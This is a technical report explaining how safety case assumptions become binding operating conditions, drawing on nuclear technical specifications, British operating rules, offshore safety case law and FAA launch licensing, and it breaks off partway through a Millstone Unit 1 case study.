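# Turning safety case assumptions into binding operating conditions

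## What a safety case assumes and what makes a condition binding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and other hazardous systems write safety cases for their regulators and their own staff. Every safety case includes assumptions that it does not prove but that its conclusion depends on, for instance that a pressure stays below a certain figure or that a fitter inspects a valve every year. Regulated industries therefore turn many assumptions into operating conditions, which are limits, restrictions or required states that someone has to maintain while the system runs. A safety case for an AI model relies on similar assumptions about who uses the model and for what.

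### Claims, evidence and what goes unproved

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a safety case to make claims and link them to evidence through reasoned arguments. ONR's *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for its inspectors, gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel remains an intact barrier to fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The evidence may be calculations, test results or years of operating records. ONR also wants a safety case to set out its key assumptions, the basis for them, and how sensitive the case is to them. Operating conditions are an output of the analysis, as are maintenance requirements and training.

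Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where rectangles called goals state the claims and circles refer to the evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) provides two elements for describing the setting of a claim. A context element fixes the claim's scope or meaning, often by referring to a document or defining a term. An assumption element, an oval marked with an A, holds an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", such as that all credible hazards have been identified. A goal with an assumption attached is asserted only where the assumption is true, and the assumption also applies to the whole argument beneath that goal. In practice, a sentence like "the machine works indoors" could go in either element. It would read as a definition in a context element and as something that might turn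 out false in an assumption element, but neither element requires anyone to keep the machine indoors.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) interpret a goal G with an attached assumption A as the conditional claim "G given A". Claims higher up the diagram inherit the condition, and nobody can drop it without separate confidence in A. So a safety case shows that the system is safe if A holds. It doesn't show that A holds, which is usually someone else's job to establish.

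### Assumption, condition, instruction, barrier

Suppose a town builds a wooden footbridge. The engineer calculates that the beams will carry any crowd of walkers, assuming that no vehicle ever drives onto the deck. At this stage, the assumption is only written down in a file.

The council then creates an operating condition by banning motor vehicles from the bridge and making the parks department answerable for the ban. The department tells its gardeners to leave the van at the gate and take their tools across by barrow. This is an instruction, because it describes what staff do to meet the condition, and the department can rewrite it without changing the ban. Alternatively, the council can build a flight of stone steps at each end, a physical barrier that stops vans whether or not anyone has read the ban.

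Nuclear sites make the same distinctions. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, published in 2026, uses the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The maximum number of cans in the glovebox is the kind of limit that British sites call an operating rule and American plants put in their technical specifications. The procedure for moving cans in and out is an instruction. A limit that the plant physically cannot exceed does not need a rule.

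A condition is binding when someone other than the operator can impose consequences for breaching it. The vehicle ban is binding if an outside inspector can fine the parks department or close the bridge over a breach, but not if the department wrote the ban for itself and can waive it. When the ban is binding, the department is the duty holder, the body legally responsible for keeping the condition. This obliges the department to keep A true but does not guarantee that A is true, since a driver can still miss the sign and put the same load on the bridge as if there were no ban. Simple probability can put an upper limit on the risk from A being false despite the condition.

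### What a broken assumption costs

The chance of harm splits into two parts, one for when the assumption holds and one for when it fails:

P(harm) = P(harm | A holds) × P(A holds) + P(harm | A fails) × P(A fails)

The upright bar means "given that". No probability exceeds 1, so putting 1 in place of both P(A holds) and P(harm | A fails) can only raise the total. That leaves a bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A holds) + P(A fails)

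Suppose a safety case shows that the chance of harm on any one day is one in a million if A holds, but in practice people break A on 1% of days. The upper bound on the daily chance of harm is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or about one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the figure in the safety case. Better engineering analysis hardly lowers this bound, because almost all of it comes from the breaches. Even if the analysis reduced the one in a million to one in ten million, the bound would still be about one in a hundred.

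Both probabilities have to cover the same period. If breaches occur at random on 1% of days, the chance of at least one in a year is about 97%, so adding a daily breach rate to an annual risk of harm gives a meaningless result.

The bound is also a worst case, since it treats every breach as an accident, and most breaches are not. If only one breach in a thousand leads to harm, the full formula gives about eleven in a million per day, which is far below one in a hundred but still eleven times the risk claimed in the safety case. Estimating that one-in-a-thousand figure requires an analysis of the system with the assumption broken, which an argument that assumes A doesn't need to include.

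Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophe, with A standing for "the argument is sound". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If those two assumed chances stay the same, a lower reported risk means that a larger share of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

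Reliability engineers met the problem in safety cases themselves. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider an expert who believes that the chance of a system failing on each demand is below y, but has doubt x about that belief, including doubt about the assumptions behind it. In the worst case the chance of failure is x + y − xy, a slightly tighter form of the bound above. Supporting an overall figure of one in a thousand by arguing for one in ten thousand requires 99.91% confidence in the argument. An overall figure of one in a hundred thousand requires more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that real experts would ever claim that much, or be believed if they did.

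A safety case with many assumptions is weaker because the doubts add up. Twenty assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false, could leave a 20% chance that at least one is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this "sum of doubts" method to a safety case about cyber misuse of AI. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the method for general use, because the calculated confidence falls with every layer of the argument and largely ignores how the argument is built. Their objection is fair where two lines of evidence support each other. It applies less to sideclaims, their term for the conditions a step of reasoning depends on, because good evidence elsewhere in the step does not make up for doubt about a condition. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about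 software and a separate analysis gives 90%, for a combined 99.5%. But the step also relies on the two methods being independent, and with only 90% confidence in that, the total drops to just under 90%.

### Credit for compliance

An operating condition therefore counts in a safety case only if there is evidence that people comply with it. Publishing the rule lowers P(A fails) only if drivers read the sign and gardeners use the barrow.

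Herd and colleagues calculate belief in a statement as r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2), where r is the number of observations in favour of the statement and s the number against. If each check on a condition counts as an observation, a new condition that nobody has checked has a belief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. After 98 checks without a breach, belief is 0.98, and splitting the remaining uncertainty evenly gives an expected 1% chance of a breach. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million clean checks. The checks must also be representative, and an inspection that staff knew about in advance probably isn't.

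Compliance can fail because the people who run a system are never told what its safety case assumes. In 2006, 14 service personnel died when an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss, which ONR now recommends to its inspectors, found that operators at the aircraft's base did not know the original Nimrod safety case existed. The full safety case could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer.

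### Three things to do with an assumption

Engineers can design an assumption in, impose it as a condition, or watch it as a forecast.

Designing an assumption in means changing the system so that the assumption can hardly fail, as with the stone steps. Where this is practical, it is usually the best choice because it does not depend on anyone's attention. But the steps shut out wheelchairs as well as vans, and the protection may not last. If a later council replaces the steps with a ramp, the van can get back on, quite possibly without anyone remembering what the steps were for.

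Imposing a condition makes sense when an identifiable person controls whether an assumption holds and the assumption cannot sensibly be built into the structure. When no one controls whether it holds, it can be monitored instead. The footbridge calculation, for example, may also assume that floods stay below the deck. The council can read a gauge every winter and call the engineer back if the water starts rising higher than the calculation allowed.

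Leveson (2014), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, bases a method on monitoring assumptions. The method ties warning signs to the assumptions of the particular system, so that each sign indicates that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. Companies have tended instead to look for general signs that suit any plant, such as a maintenance backlog. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) describes a similar idea, "signposts", which are changes, such as new construction, that call for a fresh assessment. It also describes "shaping actions", which prevent the violation of an assumption and include both interlocks and procedural checks. Grouping these two together obscures an important difference, because a procedure works only when a busy person remembers it, while an interlock doesn't depend on memory. One of the presentation's examples is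 the assumption that one pilot will call out a change in the automatic throttle's mode to the other, and the listed control is a callout procedure.

The way an assumption is treated can change. The number of walkers on the footbridge at once is a forecast until the council agrees to cap it, and a turnstile would build the cap into the design. ONR recognises operating rules that turn estimates in a risk analysis into limits, for example on how often staff carry out a certain task.

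### From assumption to binding condition

For an assumption that someone is going to impose, the conversion takes six steps.

1. Choose. Pick the assumptions that matter to safety and that a duty holder can actually keep. The vehicle ban qualifies and the flood level does not. ONR tells its inspectors to challenge rules that serve commercial targets, and to look hard at any that management has introduced without support from the safety case.

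2. Word. State a limit, in terms that the people on site can measure or see. "No motor vehicles" will do; "avoid heavy loads" leaves every driver to judge. ONR discourages qualifiers such as "approximately" and asks for enough margin that an error in measurement cannot hide a breach.

3. Bind. Name the duty holder, and give someone outside the organisation the power to act on a breach.

4. Check. Arrange surveillance, the scheduled checks that show whether the condition is being met. ONR prefers continuous monitoring where that is reasonably practicable. The parks department might manage a camera, or a weekly look for tyre marks.

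5. Respond. Settle in advance what happens after a breach, who must do it and how fast. If a van has crossed, the department closes the bridge until an engineer has examined the beams.

6. Change. Review the condition as experience comes in, and alter it only together with the analysis behind it. When the council wants to admit mobility scooters, the engineer recalculates first and the sign changes afterwards. ONR warns about the opposite habit, the "temporary" rule that stays in force for years because nobody has gone back to the safety case to justify it or withdraw it.

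## How nuclear operating limits are derived from the safety analysis

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States must submit a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and includes calculations of what would happen in a range of accidents. Those calculations depend on many assumptions, such as how hot the reactor was running when the accident began and which pumps started afterwards. Since 1968, a federal rule has turned many of these assumptions into operating conditions called technical specifications. The rule, *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36 in the Code of Federal Regulations), requires them to be "derived from the analyses and evaluation" in the report. The applicant drafts them, and they become part of the operating licence once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them.

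In the simplest case, the operating limit is a number copied from the safety analysis. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch, measured above atmospheric pressure). The plant's limit is then also 1,325 psig. The reactor might still be safe above that pressure, but the analysis would no longer show it.

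Most limits are harder to derive because an analysis has far more inputs than anyone could enforce, and operators can't read some of the important ones off a gauge.

### The six categories in the US rule

Safety limits restrict process variables, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the Commission's permission.

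Safety system settings are the values at which automatic protection acts. Where a variable has a safety limit, engineers must choose the setting so that the protection corrects the problem before the variable reaches the limit.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment capability needed to run the plant safely, such as the number of emergency pumps that must be in working order. If a condition isn't met, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy in the specifications, which usually has a time limit.

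Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is meeting the other limits.

Design features are materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if altered and that the categories above don't cover. The stone steps on the footbridge would belong here, because listing them would stop a later council from replacing them with a ramp without first considering safety.

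Administrative controls cover how the company organises and manages the plant, including its procedures, records, audits and reports.

Applicants must also submit a summary of the reasons, known as the bases, for each specification except those covering administrative controls. The bases do not become part of the specifications.

### Four criteria for a limiting condition

A plant could have an almost endless list of limiting conditions, so the rule includes a test for what belongs on it. According to NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Combustion Engineering Plants* (2001), the Commission set out the criteria in a 1993 policy statement and later wrote them into 10 CFR 50.36. That amendment dates from 1995, and plants with older licences do not have to revise their specifications to match. An item needs a limiting condition if it meets any one of four criteria:

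1. It is an installed instrument that detects, and shows in the control room, serious deterioration of the vessel and pipework that hold the coolant.
2. It is a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that serves as a starting condition in the analysis of certain accidents. These are the accidents and disturbances the plant is designed to survive, where a barrier against the release of fission products fails or comes under threat.
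3. It is equipment on the main path to a safe outcome in one of those accidents, so it has to work for the accident to stay under control.
4. It is equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are, has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

The second criterion requires a limiting condition for each starting value assumed in an accident analysis where a barrier fails or is at risk. Every accident analysis assumes a starting state, meaning a power level, coolant pressure, temperature and flow rate. Its result holds only if the plant was in that state, or a milder one, when the accident began. In Westinghouse plants, one such specification covers coolant pressure, temperature and flow together. It is stricter than the safety limits for the reactor core, so that conditions can worsen during a disturbance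 without crossing those limits.

The third criterion does the same for assumptions about what happens after an accident begins. For example, if the analysis relies on a pump starting, the pump must have a limiting condition for operation.

Assumptions about people are more likely to be left out of the operating limits. The third and fourth criteria apply only to structures, systems and components, so they do not cover an estimate of how often technicians carry out a risky job. The second criterion would cover that estimate only if it were also a starting condition of an accident analysis. Some such assumptions can go under administrative controls, and the Commission may add any specification it finds appropriate, but neither provision requires anyone to look for them.

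The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many countries use in their own regulations. Its 2022 *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* states that one reason for setting limits on normal operation is to keep the plant running in the way its safety analysis assumed.

### Britain's six types of operating rule

British law has no equivalent list of categories. Each site's licence requires the company to produce a safety case that identifies every limit and condition needed for safety, whether explicit or implicit, and whether or not it is labelled an operating rule. ONR's 2026 guide to operating rules, NS-TAST-GD-035, describes six types, which overlap and aren't meant to be a complete list. The last column of the table gives the nearest American category.

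| Type | What it fixes | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Boundaries for measurable quantities such as temperature, power or acidity | Safety limits; limiting conditions |
| Operational | Minimum working equipment, permitted plant configurations, staffing | Limiting conditions; administrative controls |
| Protective | The values at which safety systems act | Safety system settings |
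| Time-based | Intervals between checks, time allowed with equipment out of service, time for operators to act | Surveillance requirements; limiting conditions |
| Theoretical | The point at which something physical happens, such as a component failing or fuel cladding melting | Safety limits |
| Capturing underlying assumptions | Things the safety case takes for granted, such as how often or for how long staff do a task | None |

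The last type covers what the American criteria leave out. Suppose analysts estimate the yearly risk of dropping a heavy container by multiplying the chance of a drop on each lift by 50 lifts a year. If the site gets busier and does 200 lifts a year, the risk is four times the figure in the safety case. Every instrument still reads normal and every crane passes its inspection, so nothing alerts the staff. A limit of 50 lifts a year lets them catch the increase by counting lifts.

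### Tests of a sound rule

ONR also gives inspectors tests for judging how a company has written its rules. A rule should be a limit or condition, not an instruction, and it should be unambiguous. It should be meaningful, which means operators can understand and readily measure the quantity it limits. Finally, it should be simple, practicable, manageable and robust.

Whether a quantity of plutonium can start a chain reaction depends on, among other things, its mass, its arrangement, and whether nearby materials slow neutrons down or reflect them back. A rule that included all of these factors would permit every safe arrangement, but staff would need a physicist to help them apply it. ONR prefers a rule that allows one container of a given type in a given glovebox. This forbids many safe arrangements, but anyone can check by looking that the rule is being followed.

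To show that a rule is practicable, the safety case needs evidence that people and equipment can do what it requires in the time available. ONR wants safety case writers to work with operators and human factors specialists early on. A set of rules is manageable if operators have the capacity to follow it. ONR prefers one simple limit that covers several related faults to several slightly different limits.

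A robust operating limit allows for errors and gaps in measurement. Suppose an analysis supports a temperature of up to 300°C. The thermometer may read 3 degrees low and drift by another 2 degrees between calibrations, and the temperature may rise by 5 degrees between readings. With a limit of 300°C, the true temperature could reach 310°C while every entry in the log showed compliance, so the limit has to be 290°C.

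### Surrogate parameters

The requirement that operators can measure the quantity is often the hardest to meet, because the quantity that matters most for safety may not be directly measurable. Reactor fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. As long as the water touching a tube boils in small bubbles, it carries heat away well, and the metal stays only slightly hotter than the boiling point. If the tube gives off too much heat, a film of steam forms around it and the metal heats up sharply. The metal can then react with the water and weaken until the tube releases radioactive material. Engineers call the change from bubbles to film "departure from nucleate boiling", and the control room has no gauge for it.

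When a quantity can't be measured directly, engineers use surrogate parameters, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. NRC's current standard specifications for Westinghouse plants state the safety limit as a minimum ratio of the heat flow at which a steam film would form to the actual heat flow. The sample value is 1.17, which individual plants can replace with their own. Operators can't observe this ratio, so they also have limits on combinations of reactor power, coolant pressure and coolant temperature, which they can observe.

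The IAEA guide traces coolant temperature, a surrogate for cladding temperature, from normal operation to an accident. A change in power demand might push the temperature above its usual range until it sets off an alarm, and the operators bring it back down. If they are slow, the temperature may pass the limit for normal operation, but they can still correct it by hand. If it reaches the safety system setting, automatic protection takes over. The protection takes time to work, so the temperature keeps rising for a while, and the setting has to be low enough that the temperature peaks below the safety limit. Only an accident worse than those the plant was designed for should push it past that limit.

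When an operating limit is set on a surrogate such as coolant temperature, the assumption that the cladding stays cool enough becomes two assumptions. The first is that the coolant stays below the limit, which operators can ensure. The second is that the cladding temperature follows the coolant temperature as calculated, which operators can't ensure and which stays in the safety analysis. The ratio of 1.17 depends on a similar assumption, since it applies only with two named formulas for predicting when the steam film forms. It is meant to give at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod avoids the film. An operator who keeps every reading within limits has no way of noticing if the formula is wrong for the fuel in the core.

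### One canister, two canisters, four canisters

ONR uses the glovebox example to show how one analysis can produce three different limits. The glovebox needs no surrogate measure because operators can count the canisters directly.

The danger is criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Suppose the analysis shows that a glovebox can safely hold up to four plutonium canisters, but nobody can demonstrate that five would be safe. The safety limit is then four, even though five might be harmless.

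If the work needs only one canister at a time, the limit for normal operation is one canister. This limit is based on what the work requires, even though the physics would allow more.

The design-basis limit, which bounds the faults that the safety measures must be able to control, is two canisters. Someone may well bring in a second canister by mistake, so the site needs safety measures that keep a third out. If those measures fail and a third canister goes in, the glovebox is still one canister below the safety limit.

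These margins matter more for the number of canisters than they would for a temperature. An alarm can sound as a temperature gradually rises, but the number of canisters goes directly from one to two. No intermediate value can trigger a warning, so the lowest limit has to provide it.

ONR would normally give the most prominence to the one-canister rule and the measures that keep extra canisters out. The safety limit of four canisters may get a lower grade, even though it is the limit closest to an accident, because staff can prevent the number from reaching four by keeping the second canister out.

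Sometimes the three limits cannot all have different values. If the analysis supports two canisters but not three, the design-basis limit and the safety limit are both two, and the safety case has to show that enough layers of protection remain.

### Coolant pressure from normal running to the safety limit

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that the water can get very hot without boiling. If the cladding fails, the vessel and pipes holding this water are the next barrier against a release, and the pressure limit protects them. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) explains why the limit is set where it is.

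The system has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum. During a disturbance, the engineering code for the vessel allows the pressure to rise to 110% of that, or 2,750, and the code for pipes, valves and fittings allows 120%, or 3,000. The same water fills the vessel and the piping, so the lower figure applies to both. Gauges measure from atmospheric pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch, so the safety limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch gauge (psig).

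NRC gives the normal pressure as 2,235 psig in a description of how these reactors control their pressure. The table puts all the figures on the same scale.

| Pressure | psig | Above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,235 | 0 |
| Design pressure | 2,485 | 250 |
| Safety limit, 110% of design | 2,735 | 500 |
| Test with water before first operation, 125% of design | 3,110 | 875 |

The test in the last row raises the pressure in the new system above the safety limit before any fuel is loaded.

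The trip setting, the pressure at which the reactor shuts itself down, must fall within the 500 psi between normal operating pressure and the safety limit. If the setting is too close to normal pressure, small fluctuations will cause needless shutdowns. If it is too high, the pressure may pass the safety limit before the shutdown takes effect. A setting of 2,385 psig, for example, would leave 150 psi for ordinary fluctuations and 350 psi for instrument errors and any further rise in pressure before the shutdown takes effect.

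Instrument settings also drift, so the specifications can give two figures for each one. For the signal that seals parts of the containment building when the pressure inside rises, NRC's sample values are a nominal setting of 12.05 psig and a maximum allowable value of 12.31 psig. Technicians set the instrument to the nominal setting, and it can drift up by 0.26 psi before the plant is in breach.

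The analysis behind the coolant pressure limit is deliberately pessimistic. To decide how large the safety valves must be, analysts calculate what happens if the plant suddenly loses all its electrical load and the reactor doesn't shut down directly in response. They also assume that several helpful devices do nothing, including the power-operated relief valves and the spray that lowers pressure by condensing steam. The spray limits most pressure rises in normal operation, but because the analysts didn't rely on it, the safety limit doesn't depend on keeping it in working order. They did rely on the safety valves and the automatic shutdown, and each has its own specification. Assuming that fewer devices work leaves operators with fewer conditions to meet, although the plant may need larger safety valves.

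Whether the limit applies also depends on the state of the plant. It doesn't apply during refuelling, because the bolts on the vessel's lid are not fully tight and pressure is unlikely to build up. It does apply when the reactor is shut down but still sealed, and exceeding it can be more serious then than at full power, because the steel may be cooler and less able to stretch. For reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC uses the same 110% rule, but the limit is 2,750 psig instead of 2,735 psig.

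### Where the derivation breaks down

Some quantities have no surrogate that operators can monitor in real time. ONR gives the example of gas pressure inside fuel pins, which staff calculate from the reactor's operating records, so they learn about a breach only after it has happened. ONR accepts such checks if the safety case justifies them, and it prefers validated software or look-up tables to hand calculations. Because these checks can't prevent a breach, the limit needs enough margin to cover everything that might happen between calculations.

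There can also be too many limits. Under the US rule, if a licence has no designated technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as the specifications. Every assumption and incidental description of the plant in the report would then be a condition. This leaves nothing out, but operators could hardly run a reactor under so many conditions.

Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. ONR asks companies to merge related limits into one that is strict enough for all of them, which leaves operators less freedom. In the United States, many companies move items that don't meet the four criteria out of the specifications and into a separate technical requirements manual. According to NRC's training text, revising the specifications is costly and slow, whereas a company can change this manual through its own controlled process without asking NRC to amend the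 licence. Fire suppression systems are among the items that have been moved out of the specifications, although the licence still refers to the arrangements that now cover them. Moving an item makes the remaining list easier to follow, but it can also make the condition less binding by giving the duty holder more power to change it.

Finally, a limit may have no traceable source. ONR wants a "golden thread" from each rule back to the safety case, and the IAEA asks for a written justification of every limit, kept somewhere accessible such as the control room. The 2,735 psig limit can be traced in this way, and anyone with the bases can quickly redo the arithmetic. Companies prepared early American specifications plant by plant, and the results varied widely in technical content and in how plant staff and inspectors interpreted them. NRC began issuing standard versions in the 1970s.

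When the link between an operating limit and the safety analysis is missing, nobody can say what would go wrong beyond the limit. Engineers who replace a pump can't tell whether the number should change, and managers who want to relax it have no analysis to check their proposal against. Even the standard specifications don't remove this risk entirely. ONR, which allows British plants to use the American format, warns that the link can become complex and expects companies to have clear procedures for deriving the limits and qualified people in charge of them.

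The link between the safety case and the operating rules can also fail when the safety case relies on an assumption that nobody has turned into a rule. Britain's licence condition covers limits that are only implicit in the safety case, so the company is still responsible for them, but control room operators can't keep to a limit that nobody has written down for them.

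## How a limit gains legal force over the operator

In nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, and commercial spaceflight, the company that runs an operation also writes the document arguing that the operation is safe. Without an outside legal instrument, the company could change a limit in that document at will. Regulators use four kinds of instrument to prevent this.

The table applies each one to the footbridge. Suppose the council now needs a permit from an outside inspector. The engineer's file contains a ban on vehicles, a calculation that holds for up to 200 walkers at once, and a description of how gardeners wheel their tools across in barrows.

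| Legal form | Where regulators use it | What the council must do |
|---|---|---|
| Selected limits copied into the licence | US reactors | Keep vehicles off, because the inspector copied that ban into the permit |
| Standing duty to keep the limits in the operator's own case | UK nuclear sites | Keep vehicles off and the crowd to 200, even if nobody labelled the 200 as a rule |
| Duty to follow the whole document | UK offshore installations | Follow the procedures in the file, including the one for barrows |
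| Duty to keep the application true | US space launches | Run the bridge as the application described, and ask before changing anything that matters to safety |

### Limits copied into the licence

NRC's licence for the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin incorporated the technical specifications and required the company to follow them. It also capped the reactor's output at 1,673 megawatts of heat. A company that exceeds such a limit has breached its licence, and NRC doesn't have to show that the plant was in danger. The limits in an aircraft's flight manual bind pilots in a similar way.

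This form is the most precise of the four because the company and the inspector read the same approved wording, but changing a limit means changing the licence. Some limits shift whenever the company loads fresh fuel, so Kewaunee's specifications required the company to recalculate 17 of them itself before each fuel cycle, using methods NRC had already approved, and to send NRC the results. The company had even more freedom over its fire protection programme, which it could change without asking NRC, provided the change would not harm the plant's ability to shut down safely in a fire.

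An assumption that is not selected as a binding operating condition stays in the safety analysis report, where it has only indirect legal force, mainly through 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which changes a company may make without NRC approval. This gap affected Millstone Unit 1, described below, for 17 years.

### A duty to keep the limits in the operator's own case

Britain's Licence Condition 23 requires each nuclear company to identify its own operating limits in a safety case, and the condition itself lists none. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, reissued in August 2026, gives the condition's full text. The safety case must be adequate, and operations must comply with its limits at all times. A company can therefore breach the condition either by exceeding a limit or by writing a safety case that omits a necessary one. The second breach matters because the company chooses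 the limits, and a safety case that lists only a few to give the company more freedom is inadequate.

When a company breaches a limit, ONR's decision whether to prosecute depends on such things as the hazard, how far the company lost control and how far it was to blame. This applies whether or not the company had formally designated the limit as an operating rule. ONR warns its inspectors not to assume that it will normally prosecute over any breach of a designated rule, or that it normally won't if the limit was never designated.

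Limits bind British reactor operators differently from American ones, even when the documents look the same. British operators adopted American-style technical specifications, starting with Sizewell B, but those specifications are still operating rules under Licence Condition 23, so leaving a limit out of them does not release the operator from it.

The wider reach makes the requirement somewhat less precise. If a limit is only implicit, the company and the inspector may disagree about what it is, or whether a sentence in the safety case sets a limit at all. The phrase "at all times" also needs interpretation. ONR considers what is reasonably practicable and the arguments in the safety case, so the phrase may sometimes mean a check once per shift.

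Under Licence Condition 23, ONR can require the company to submit any operating rule for approval, and the company may not alter an approved rule without further approval. Unapproved rules are also binding, but the company can change them through its own procedures if the safety case supports the change. ONR (2016) reviewed its regulation of the operating reactors and found that EDF Energy, which ran them, needed approval to change any previously approved rule, however little it mattered to nuclear safety. This had created unnecessary work for both organisations. The current guide ties approval to how much regulatory control a rule needs.

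ONR wants the most important rules gathered into as few documents as practicable, with the lesser ones in operating instructions, so that staff know the limits they work under. It warns that lesser rules easily get lost when a company builds a plant in phases and submits a new safety case for each phase.

### Binding the whole document

Regulation 28 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires offshore operators in Britain, as duty holders, to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. A safety case is "current" only if it has been accepted, according to the definition in vLex's copy of the regulations (2015), so the duty does not cover a draft. Separate paragraphs of regulation 28 extend the duty to the plans that operators send the authorities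 before they work on a well or combine operations with another installation.

A breach is a crime, but the regulations provide a defence if following the document would have been dangerous. The accused must prove both that following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety in the circumstances and that there was too little time to revise the safety case. An operator who has known for months that a procedure is unsafe therefore can't use this defence. A second defence covers operators who took all reasonable precautions but committed a breach because someone else breached a duty under separate offshore management regulations.

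The duty covers procedures and arrangements, which are not the same as assumptions. Suppose a platform's safety case describes when crane drivers must stop lifting in high wind, and calculates collision risk on the assumption that two supply boats visit each week. The operator must follow the crane procedure. But a court might well not regard the number of boats as an arrangement, because it is only an input to a calculation, so a third weekly boat could invalidate the calculation without breaching regulation 28. Licence Condition 23 would instead treat the number of boats as a limit if safety depended on it, and would leave the crane procedure to a separate licence condition on operating instructions.

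The American provision goes further by turning the entire safety analysis report, not only its procedures, into technical specifications where a licence designates none. It is one of the transitional arrangements in the Code of Federal Regulations for licences issued before 16 January 1969, when the modern categories of specification took effect. The same part of the rule lets either the Commission or the company start an amendment to add proper specifications. A company that finds the whole report unworkable therefore has a strong reason to join the regulator in selecting limits from it.

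Making a whole document binding leaves few gaps in theory, but engineers wrote the text to explain a design. Someone has to decide whether "the pumps normally run at half speed" is a restriction or background. Binding the whole document may also discourage candour, because a company that describes its operations in detail takes on more duties than one that describes them vaguely.

### Keeping the application true

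The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States under rules called Part 450. *Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licensee to launch in accordance with the "representations made in its license application". Failure to do so is sufficient grounds for revoking the licence. The licensee is also responsible for keeping those representations accurate for as long as the licence lasts.

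The licensee must apply to modify the licence when a representation that is material to public safety stops being accurate. Material changes include a different type of rocket, flight path, launch site or quantity of hazardous material, and a change to any safety-critical system, policy or procedure. Read literally, the duty to launch as described in the application also covers trivial statements, even though departing from one may not require a modification.

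Two SpaceX launches in 2023 show how the FAA responds when a licensee departs from what it told the agency. According to FAA (2024), SpaceX asked in May 2023 to add a new launch control room in Florida and to drop the readiness poll its team took two hours before launch. On 18 June, SpaceX used the new room and skipped the poll without approval for either change. The FAA proposed a penalty of $175,000 for each alleged violation.

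The other launch involved a new facility for storing rocket propellant. SpaceX's licence incorporated a 2015 site plan that showed where the propellant was. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024) gives the sequence:

- On 19 July, SpaceX submitted a licence update showing the new facility.
- On 26 July, the FAA told SpaceX that it would not approve the change before the launch planned for 28 July.
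- On 28 July, SpaceX fuelled a Falcon Heavy from the new facility and launched it.

The FAA proposed a penalty of $283,009, the legal maximum for one violation, which brought the total for both launches to $633,009. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the announcement "More lawfare" and threatened to sue the agency for regulatory overreach.

The FAA did not allege in the notice that the new facility was dangerous. It needed only to compare the plan with the launch, which makes this kind of duty easy to enforce but also open to the complaint that it punishes paperwork errors. The case is limited evidence for a general duty of accuracy, for two reasons. The FAA charged the propellant launch under an older rule, section 417.11, which resembles the duty in Part 450. It also cited more specific rules, including one that allows a company to use only the explosive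 facilities in its site plan, so it did not have to rely on the general duty alone.

A duty of accuracy can catch changes that nobody thought to list, such as a new control room. But it delays the operator, because each material change has to wait for the regulator's approval. The US government is trying to reduce these delays. In October 2026, *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes to Streamline Part 450 Commercial Launch* (SatNews, 2026) reported five proposed changes to Part 450 licensing. A month later, *FAA Proposes Flight Abort and Reentry Changes to Part 450 Space Rules* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that the FAA also planned a licensing overhaul in 2027.

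### Millstone Unit 1

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down because radioactive material in it continues to decay, but the heat falls with time. At refuelling, crews move some or all of the fuel into a pool of water. The longer they wait before starting, the less heat the pool's cooling system has to remove.

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, which ran Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, calculated two heat loads for the spent fuel pool in its safety analysis report. The normal load came from part of the core after 150 hours of decay, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove it. The second load, which the company called "abnormal" or "emergency", was larger and came from the full core after 250 hours. Removing it also required the shutdown cooling system, which mainly cools the reactor.

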